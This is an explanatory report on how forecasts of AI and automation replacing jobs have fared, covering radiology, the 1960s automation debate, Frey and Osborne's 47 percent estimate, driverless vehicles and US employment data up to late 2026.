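Software that reports some scans without a radiologist has now reached the European market. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certificate, the CE mark, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms on its own, the first such certificate for breast screening. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that at least one radiologist still reads every other scan, and that the certificate covers only organised screening of women without symptoms. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes an earlier European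 approval for ChestLink, which checks chest X-rays for 75 abnormalities and writes the report itself if it finds none.

Letting software report some mammograms by itself could save much more reading than MASAI did. Double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings, and MASAI's 44 percent reduction would bring that down to 112. If software reported 60 of the 100 by itself and one radiologist read each of the rest, only 40 readings would remain. No large trial has yet shown that this is safe with Vara's product. The company's main study, which Vara funded and which covered more than 460,000 women, compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading, according to MedTech Dive. Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch "tomorrow".

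### What changes in a new hospital

A model that does well in a trial may do worse elsewhere. Vara attributes this to different mammography machines, different clinic routines, and changes in who attends, as when a country extends screening to other ages. Its announcement includes no figures for the size of the effect, but the company built a second system to monitor for it. That system tracks each clinic's cancer detection and the share of women it calls back for more tests, and returns the clinic to full human reading if either moves outside set limits. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, tests the software on a clinic's own X-rays before the clinic starts using it.

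Doctors' reactions can lower accuracy as well. In the 1990s, US clinics widely adopted FDA-endorsed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Wachter writes that its accuracy then "plummeted" in community practice, which he blames on how doctors responded to it. A radiologist afraid of missing a cancer will probably order a biopsy of a spot the software flags, even if she would have called it harmless on her own.

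Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford University, uses a hypothetical case to explain why hospitals might still want a radiologist to work alongside AI. If AI finds 95 percent of lung nodules, a radiologist finds 90 percent, and their misses are unrelated, the radiologist will catch 90 percent of the nodules the AI misses, and together they will find 99.5 percent. This requires the radiologist to judge each scan independently of the AI. Smithsonian magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. If the radiologist always defers to the software, the pair is no more accurate than the software alone and costs far more.

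After ten years, the 2016 forecast of capability is partly right. AI equals or beats radiologists at many well-defined reading tasks, which very few people in 2016 would have called obvious. But no cleared product reads the full range of images that a general radiologist sees. One commenter proposed counting the forecast as correct if, by November 2026, only the legal requirement for a doctor kept deep learning from replacing radiologists completely. AI has not met that standard in practice at any hospital. Products on sale lag behind the newest models, so the gap between AI and radiologists may be smaller than the FDA's list suggests.

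### What happened to the jobs

The advice has fared much worse. Most of the current US figures come from a Fortune article, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A New York Times report, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), covers the Mayo Clinic, which invested early in AI for radiology.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
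|---|---|---|---|
| Active US radiologists | Up about 10% | Ten years to 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Up 55%, to more than 400 | 2016 to May 2025 | Lohr |
| Open US job postings | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open over 60 days | May 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average US pay | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| US training places | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year | 2025 | Gans |

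Gans gives a lower figure for pay, $520,000, which he says is 48 percent more than in 2015. The two figures probably describe consecutive years, since $571,000 less the 9 percent rise is about $524,000. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so the real increase in pay is closer to 10 percent.

Some medical students appear to have listened to Hinton. Wachter reports that radiology had always been hard to get into, but in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of its training places. He attributes this to fear of AI. By 2024 the number of US students choosing the field had nearly doubled.

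Hospitals would have caused a serious shortage if they had followed Hinton's advice too. Training takes at least five years after medical school, so a halt from 2017 would have removed the five classes that qualified between 2022 and 2026. At around 1,100 people a class, the country would be short of 5,500 radiologists on top of its existing vacancies. The advice left no room for error in the forecast, because a shortage of radiologists takes years to fix.

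The 600 missing staff that Jones describes in the San Francisco Bay Area are not radiologists but technologists, who operate the scanners and do not interpret the images. Jones also worries that AI is taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, and radiologists face a similar problem. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If Wu is right, hospitals will have to keep teaching people to read scans even after AI reads most of them.

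### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Hinton has explained his mistake twice. In an email to Lohr in May 2025, he said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. That explanation defends his prediction but not his advice to "stop training radiologists", which concerned the whole job even if he was thinking only of images.

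Hinton was franker in an interview released on 8 June, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said his forecast had missed partly because demand for health care is elastic, so hospitals order more scans when AI makes reading them cheaper. He also said he had not known much about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted of interpreting scans. He called himself "way early" and said he did not know for sure whether there would be more or fewer radiologists in future.

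His point about the job has good support. Radiologists also supervise scans, advise surgeons, teach, and talk to patients. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by Deena Mousa, says that diagnosis takes up a minority of their time, and Gans puts it at about a third. If AI took over that third entirely, each radiologist could do 1.5 times as much work, far less than the ten times in Hinton's later forecasts. The article's estimate may be too low for some radiologists. A reader of the copy in Understanding AI objected that it comes from a 2012 study of hospital staff, whereas many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Hinton's student had an unusual job, but some radiologists do have jobs like his, and they are much more exposed to AI.

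Hinton's point about demand is weaker than it sounds. US radiology caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had taken over reading, which is a third of the job, the number of radiologists needed would have fallen to 83 percent of the old total (1.25 × 2/3). Instead, the number rose. Growing demand can explain this only if AI saved far less labour than Hinton supposes, which seems to be what happened. According to Wachter, most radiologists do not find that today's tools make them more efficient, except for screening tools.

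AI saves radiologists a modest amount of time. Theodora Potretzke, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan because software now measures the organ's volume, which she used to do largely by hand. Rad AI, Jeff Chang's company, says its software for writing the conclusions of reports saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift. AI has probably done more to increase demand for radiologists at the scanning stage, where scanner manufacturers use it to take and clean up images faster. This makes scans cheaper and creates more work for radiologists. An ageing population and wider health insurance have also increased demand, and nobody has worked out how much of the growth each factor explains.

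Legal and payment rules also keep doctors in charge of reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA reviews software one finding at a time, which can cost a company more than $1 million per finding, and a developer who retrains a model needs a new approval. Gans, citing Mousa, writes that private insurers also have a reason to want a doctor in charge, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a careless radiologist harms fewer patients.

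### Whether radiology shows anything about other jobs

Jensen Huang and others treat radiology as proof that automating a task leaves the job intact. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the case is too unusual for that, because three barriers protect radiologists:

- Patients may not use AI in place of a radiologist. West checked ten AI radiology products, chosen by a chatbot at random, and found none that a patient could legally use.
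- Hospitals cannot bill for AI as they bill for a doctor. Only one of the ten products had a billing code, and it applied only in combination with human work.
- Malpractice insurance does not cover AI that reads scans alone, and radiology is among the specialties that patients sue most.

A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore lose income and take on legal risk, however good the software was. West adds that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited. When employers have more vacancies than applicants, weaker demand first removes vacancies, and employment need not fall. On this view, any damage from AI would show up in pay rather than headcount.

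Ten products is a small sample. If a quarter of all products were open to patients, a random ten would still include none about 6 percent of the time. The commenter titotal objected, more importantly, that patients were never going to buy the software themselves. The realistic route is for a hospital to do the scan and send the image to an AI company. West replied that the rules depend on who has a licence, and quoted an FDA authorisation that limits one stroke product to specialists and people with similar training. Titotal also suggested that the law may be strict because the products are not yet good enough, in which case the barriers are partly evidence about AI's ability.

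That objection has gained force since. European regulators allowed software to report some mammograms alone once a company had both an accurate model and a way to monitor it. This was a narrow task, and approval came about ten years after developers began aiming for it. McGill Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, by a Canadian radiologist, expects cost to weaken the requirement for human review further, because it will be an obvious thing to cut once a finance ministry can see what it pays for a human to look at every image. Legal protection of this kind delays job losses, perhaps for a long time, but doesn't rule them out.

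None of West's three barriers, however, stops a licensed radiologist from using AI to work faster. A hospital could lawfully reach the ten-to-one ratio that Hinton forecasts for office work by keeping one radiologist to sign the reports and letting nine go. The MASAI trial shows a possible first step, with 44 percent fewer readings and a doctor still on every scan. If AI had made radiologists in general that much faster, their pay should have fallen by West's own test, unless demand had grown to match. Pay rose instead. The law requires hospitals to keep some radiologists, but it doesn't explain why they want more.

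Gans draws a broader lesson by comparing radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows that the air is safe, although its death could have another cause. Radiologists looked like the easiest professionals to replace, yet they are thriving, so he argues that workers in less exposed jobs should take some comfort. This holds only if those workers face the same conditions as radiologists. Call centre workers, for example, need no licence, and no public insurer requires a human to take the calls. Hinton also contrasted the two jobs in June 2026, when he said that demand for call centres was "not so elastic" and that AI would replace everyone in them. By Revelio Labs' estimate, worldwide call centre employment has fallen since the end of 2023, despite growth in the Philippines. The number of US radiologists has grown, as one would expect from West's argument.

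People disagree about how many jobs resemble radiology. West says few people are protected in this way, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* suspects that most office jobs exist because a law, or something close to a law, requires a human. Two of the four occupations in Suleyman's forecast have some protection of this kind. Courts require a lawyer to answer for a brief, and company audits need a qualified accountant's signature. Project managers and marketing staff have no such protection, so a firm could replace them with any software that does their work.

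## Earlier forecasts of rapid automation, from the 1960s to driverless vehicles

Hinton's ten-year forecast for radiologists reached its deadline in 2026, but some older forecasts about machines and work reached theirs decades ago. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, expected machines to match people at any kind of work within twenty years, and a committee of American intellectuals warned the president of lasting mass unemployment. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Company heads then predicted when driverless cars would arrive, and other forecasters expected truck drivers to lose their jobs.

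### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. Writers disagree about whether the sentence comes from a book he published in 1960 or from *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

He had set out his reasoning in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, with whom he had built a program that proved theorems in logic. They said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", in a passage that Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints. They expected these abilities to grow rapidly until machines could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They thought much of this would happen within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. A computer did not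 beat the world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

The weak step in these forecasts was treating progress on logic and chess as progress on everything. Both have fixed rules and a clear test of success, and most jobs have neither. Some people saw this at the time. In a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote of "the colossal job that remains to be done" and described how people constantly pick out the patterns that matter from a mass of data, which computers could barely do.

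In 1983, when his forecast had at most two years left to come true, Simon said in a talk that the whole field of AI was "directed at inducing computers" to do the clever things people do when they think, as Creative Computing (1983) reported. He was describing the field's aim, not something it had achieved. His forecast did not come true by either deadline.

Simon did not expect mass unemployment, however. He thought that average family income would reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the year 2000, and that families would find ways to spend it all. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at this. Heilbroner pointed out that at the same growth rate families would have $224,000 a year within a century, and he believed that demand would hit a ceiling long before then. If he was right, people would eventually buy no more even if prices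 fell, and automation would destroy jobs. Incomes grew about half as much as Simon predicted, so his claim that families would spend $28,000 remains untested, but demand showed no sign of a ceiling at the incomes they did reach.

Simon also made an undated forecast, which held up. In a 1960 essay he argued that computers would take over routine, rule-based work because it is easy to program. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, credit him with predicting the decline of routine jobs and with being careful not to say how long it would take. They do not mention that in the same period he predicted machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. Between 1999, almost forty years after the essay, and 2018, US employment fell by 80 percent for word processors and typists and by 90 percent for telephone operators, according to Michael Handel's 2022 study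 for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals, in weapons, civil rights and production. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. The committee was most concerned with what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. It wrote that cybernation would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity while needing "progressively less human labor".

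The committee declined to forecast the pace, writing that "no responsible observer" would try. But it said that a permanent jobless class already existed and that the problem was immediate, so the following few years are a fair test of its claims.

The committee noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, and expected growth to speed up further. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more, and the official figure left out people who had given up looking for work. Including them, the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs, not the official 4 million, which would put joblessness at 10 or 11 percent. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It concluded that incomes could no longer depend on jobs and that the government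 should guarantee every family an adequate income.

Another forecaster of the time, the psychologist Donald Michael, expected that in twenty years most citizens would be unable to understand the computerised world they lived in, according to a 1974 article reprinted by Symmetrical Data Security (2023). The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a hearing that July on bills to create a national commission on automation.

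Contrary to the committee's fears, private employers added nearly 10 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Growth picked up in the late 1960s, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent and, as Handel puts it, the issue "faded into the background". Unemployment also fell among Black Americans, whom the committee called the hardest hit, though it stayed about twice as high as among white Americans. The memorandum put the number of US jobs at 69 million. By 2019 there were 163 million, more than twice as many, while the population had grown by about 70 percent.

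The committee was wrong about both productivity and demand. Productivity growth later slowed, to about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. The committee had written that it was proving impossible to raise demand fast enough, and that the economy had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising. The economy grew by more than $40 billion in 1965, helped by a large tax cut and then by spending on the Vietnam War. In its report, the national commission stressed government spending and tax policy as ways to keep demand high enough for full employment, according to a contemporary review in the New York Review of Books.

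The committee has a partial defence, since it had warned that military spending was propping up employment, and that spending then rose. It was also right to look beyond the unemployment rate. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97 percent in the mid-1960s to about 89 percent in the 2020s, although economists disagree about how much of the decline technology caused.

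An optimistic forecast from the 1960s also proved wrong. In response to the committee, an article that CESJ (2012) reprints predicted that unemployment in 1980 would be no higher than when the article was written. The rate averaged about 7 percent in 1980, up from about 5 percent in 1964, mainly because of a recession. Judging the two sides by the 1980 rate alone would therefore wrongly favor the committee.

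### How Frey and Osborne got 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. Frey is an economist, and Osborne works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. Their method had five steps.

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering 138 million US jobs, from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.
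2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand. The question was whether computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought it could do all of them, and otherwise a 0.
3. They chose nine O\*NET measures of things computers were bad at: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.
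4. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine measures, then used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.
5. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk, and added up the jobs in each group.

The model in step 4 gives each occupation a score f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

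A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a score of 3 gives 0.95. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 percent of jobs, medium-risk ones for 19 percent and low-risk ones for 33 percent.

The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in occupations that scored above 0.7, not the share of jobs the model expected computers to be able to do. Multiplying the jobs in each group by the lowest and highest probabilities in that group puts the expected share between 39 and 70 percent.

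Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half the labelled occupations and checking its predictions for the other half, repeating this 100 times. The best version scored 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This score measured agreement with their own labels, and nobody could yet know whether those labels were right. The researchers had also labelled only the occupations they were most sure about, so the model may have done much worse on the remaining 632, which included the unclear cases.

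Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which would mean 2023 to 2033. They also wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. They later stressed this, saying that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address pace.

That defence is only partly right, because they did make predictions in the 2013 paper, even if these can't be checked to the exact year. They treated the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and expected computers to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon". They also expected a first wave to take most jobs in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support work, followed by a slowdown until computers became better at creative and social tasks.

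The Washington think tank ITIF and Handel both checked a much stronger claim than Frey and Osborne had made. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), written to debunk their study, summarised it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs over twenty years. Handel also reads it as a forecast of a 47 percent fall in employment.

### Why another method gave 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that computers replace tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation and retail salespeople 92 percent. In a US survey, only 24 percent of the clerks and 4 percent of the salespeople did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate.

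Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's international survey of adult skills, in which workers report what they do at work. They knew only the broad occupational group of each American in the survey, so they assigned each one all the Frey and Osborne probabilities that might apply. They then estimated how these probabilities varied with people's tasks and characteristics, gave more weight to the probability that best fitted each person, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. They used the result to predict the probability of automation for each worker in 21 countries.

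In the United States, 9 percent of workers had jobs with an estimated automation risk above 70 percent, the same as the average across the 21 countries. The share was lowest in South Korea and Estonia, at 6 percent, and highest in Germany and Austria, at 12 percent.

Much of the fall in the share of jobs at high risk, from 47 to 9 percent, came from jobs moving a moderate distance across the 70 percent threshold. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 100 percent, while those of Arntz and colleagues cluster in the middle. A clerk whose probability drops from 98 to 65 percent leaves the high-risk group, although computers may still be able to do most of her work. A later OECD study found 14 percent of jobs above 70 percent and another 32 percent between 50 and 70. With the threshold at 50 percent, it would have put 46 percent of jobs at high risk.

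Osborne and Frey also criticised Arntz and colleagues for including sex, education and income in their model, which made a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi seem safer from automation than a man who has driven one for decades. This is a fair complaint, since a driverless taxi would replace them both. Osborne and Frey's second point was that firms simplify work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all rich-world farms still adopted the tractor. Similarly, a shop that moves online no longer needs salespeople to deal with customers face to face.

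They were less convincing when they played down differences between workers in the same occupation, because the survey of bookkeepers shows that these are large. To show that their model could improve on expert judgment, they cited waiters, whom the experts had labelled safe from automation and the model had not, and pointed to Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

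Both estimates depend on the same 70 labels, so the second is not independent evidence about what computers can do. It mainly shows that the share of jobs "at risk" depends on decisions that headlines leave out. Arntz and colleagues also said that even their 9 percent estimate was not a forecast of job losses.

### What happened to the occupations they named

Handel looked up employment in the occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples, and found data for 27. Together they grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, or 7.5 percent, slightly faster than US employment overall. The table compares some of them with the BLS's 2008 projections.

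| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2008 to 2018 | Change the BLS had projected |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +49% | +22% |
| Customer service representatives | +32% | +18% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +30% | +14% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +14% | +26% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +9% | +13% |
| Tax preparers | −10% | +3% |
| Computer programmers | −41% | −3% |
| Telemarketers | −51% | −11% |
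| All occupations | +7% | +10% |

The two steep falls were mainly due to other causes. BLS researchers attribute the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and the loss of programming jobs mostly to work moving abroad. Some programmers probably also changed titles, since jobs for application software developers rose by 429,000 over the decade while programming jobs fell by 176,000.

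Handel also calculated that an occupation would have to lose roughly a quarter of its jobs in each of two decades to shrink by 47 percent. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, but they held only 9 percent of jobs. The 81 occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the whole period lost 4.4 million in total, or 3.8 percent of all 1999 jobs. These included typists, file clerks and sewing machine operators, so the technologies responsible were decades old.

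His study is strong evidence that job losses had not begun by 2019, but for most of the period it covers, AI could do little in these occupations. The number of customer service representatives grew by 32 percent in the years before chatbots could hold a conversation, so the 2018 figure doesn't show what happened after 2022.

Other researchers asked whether Frey and Osborne had at least ranked occupations correctly. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* found that over about a decade, employment in 21 countries grew by 18 percent in low-risk jobs but only 6 percent in high-risk ones, and no country lost jobs overall. In *Behind the headline number*, the Australian economists Coelli and Borland (2019) called the predictions "anything but accurate". They compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 and found that the probabilities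 added nothing to an older method that sorts jobs by how routine they are.

Routine jobs had been declining since about 1980, as Simon expected, and Frey and Osborne put many of them in their high-risk group. Their ranking could therefore look accurate even if the new technology they were writing about had not contributed to the decline.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the latest check and covers 2019 to 2024. Occupations with a high or moderate Frey and Osborne probability did worse on employment than low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. The paper also uses a newer measure, which scores occupations by how well Microsoft's Copilot assistant handles their work. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and pay.

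The newer measure partly reverses the order in which Frey and Osborne expected occupations to be automated. They thought creative and social skills would protect workers for decades and that transport workers would be among the first to be replaced, but most drivers are still at work. According to Broady and colleagues, the occupations most exposed to AI now include writing and editing, and many of these occupations had seemed fairly safe in 2013.

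### Driverless vehicles

Company heads gave unusually clear dates for driverless cars, so these forecasts are easier to score than any of Frey and Osborne's.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Teslas needed a driver watching the road |
| Mark Fields of Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, built in large numbers for ride services | 2021 | None in service |
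| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove almost all of them |

All three forecasts were wrong. Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing the technology for them.

Forecasts of driverless vehicles led to forecasts of job losses among truck drivers. Many writers expected driverless trucks to come first because motorways are simpler than city streets, and some estimated that three million jobs were at risk. Handel points out that this total includes people who drive delivery vans and sell goods on their rounds. About 1.7 million employees drove heavy trucks, and some of them, such as cement truck drivers, did not make long motorway trips.

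Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper placed most transport workers in the first wave of automation. Heavy truck drivers, the largest group of transport workers, increased from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019, including the self-employed, and official counts put the number at about 2.2 million in 2024.

Their own analysis gave a reason to expect this. In 2013 they thought computers would struggle for another decade or two to perceive disorderly surroundings and recover from mistakes. They still assumed that sensors would soon be cheap and good enough for driving, even though much of driving consists of coping with such surroundings.

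Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone furthest in solving the problem. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and by November 2026 was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so data from the older miles may be a poor guide to the cars now on the road.

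California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, as it had earlier in the year after similar incidents in May. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

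Waymo's safety record is compatible with the ban because the 82 percent is an average over all driving, while regulators acted on rare situations that the cars handled badly even after the company had tried to fix them. Reimer thinks the public will demand cars that are "magnitudes safer" than people. An employer who wants to replace drivers therefore needs a system that also performs well in unusual conditions, which takes much longer to build than one that drives well on a normal day.

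### Whether the driving forecasts were wrong or early

Musk, Fields and Zimmer missed their dates, but they may still have been right about where the technology was going, depending on whether the measure is capability, scale or jobs.

The forecasts were nearly right about what the technology could do. Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in 2020, a year before Ford's and Lyft's deadlines. But it operated in one area with good weather and wide roads, and it still relies on remote staff who help when a car gets into trouble. Reimer objects to calling this autonomous driving because of the "human components behind the scenes".

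They were much further off on scale. If a driver gives two rides an hour, half a million rides a week is 250,000 hours of work, or about 6,250 full-time drivers, equal to 0.3 percent of the number of heavy truck drivers in 2024. Waymo's cars have covered 270 million miles in total, less than 0.01 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

These numbers could grow quickly. Waymo's weekly rides have grown fivefold in 27 months, from about 100,000 in August 2024, doubling about once a year. At that pace, Waymo would need about seven more years, until around the end of 2033, to do the work of a million full-time drivers. This assumes that it can keep expanding to new cities and building cars at the same rate, and that it resumes driving on freeways. The estimate excludes trucks, which travel mostly on freeways.

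On that schedule, a forecast that was "only early" could be off by more than a decade. A truck driver who was 50 in 2016 and left the trade because of the forecasts gave up work that would have lasted until retirement, though a driver who was 25 then may yet see the forecasts come true.

The forecast that truck drivers would lose their jobs has so far been wrong about direction as well as timing, since the number of drivers has risen. Driverless trucks could still replace them, because hardly any have been on the road yet to compete with drivers.

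Office work may not take as long to automate as driving has. A driverless taxi company has to buy and maintain a car for each simultaneous ride, and get permission from regulators in each state. A firm can give an AI system to a thousand accountants in an afternoon, and spreadsheet errors are rarely fatal. But driving is a single task with clear rules, and some of the world's best-funded companies have worked on it for more than 15 years. In February, Suleyman forecast that most office tasks would be automated within 18 months.

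## What employment data show up to late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out and about a year and a half after Amodei and Hinton made their best-known job forecasts. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

### How far the totals are from mass unemployment

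The loss of 6,000 US jobs in November 2026 means little, because the official survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 either way. The government called payrolls essentially unchanged, wording repeated in the headline of Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The whole year's figures are more informative. Monthly changes ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, with smaller losses in July and November, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports.

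Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts unemployment at 6.9 million people, which implies a labour force of about 172 million. The table shows how fast unemployment would have to rise from there to reach the forecast levels by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end.

| Unemployment rate | Where the figure comes from | Unemployed people | Average rise per month until May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
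| 4.0% | November 2026 | 6.9 million | – |
| 7% | Low end of 2009 to 2013, Berger's yardstick for mass unemployment | 12.1 million | 123,000 |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's forecast | 17.3 million | 246,000 |
| 20% | High end of Amodei's forecast | 34.5 million | 657,000 |

During the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment rose by about 350,000 people a month for 22 months. To reach Amodei's lower figure now, unemployment would have to rise about 70 percent as fast for nearly twice as long.

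The unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat better than it is. It fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. If all 1 million were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably retired, and lower immigration also shrinks the labour force, so the decline may have had nothing to do with AI.

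Economists disagree about what the November figures mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients the report was "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job have one and employers cannot find more workers. But employers usually have to raise pay when workers are scarce, and hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. The industry figures do not look like an AI shock either. The biggest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

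Healthy national job figures can hide severe losses in one part of the economy. In June, Axios (2026) described the job market as bad for many white-collar professionals but pretty healthy overall, and compared this to the "China shock" of the 2000s, when Chinese imports destroyed US factory jobs. Economists later estimated those losses at roughly two million jobs, yet national unemployment was below 5 percent in 2006. Any effect of AI would probably appear first in particular occupations and age groups.

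### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to compare people of the same age in different occupations. The three Stanford researchers published the first version in August 2025, and the latest covers data up to June 2026.

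1. They took the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021, which between them had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.
2. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure, using existing estimates of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could affect.
3. They measured how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, in the two most exposed groups and in the other three.
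4. They repeated this for older workers, as a check on whether something besides AI had hurt the exposed occupations as a whole.

Employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

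The 19 percent shortfall compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it also grows when workers move from the first group to the second. Suppose each group has 100 young workers and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs. Employment is then 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a shortfall of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. Some of this movement has probably happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 percent. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent over the same period, so young workers did fare worse overall than that older group.

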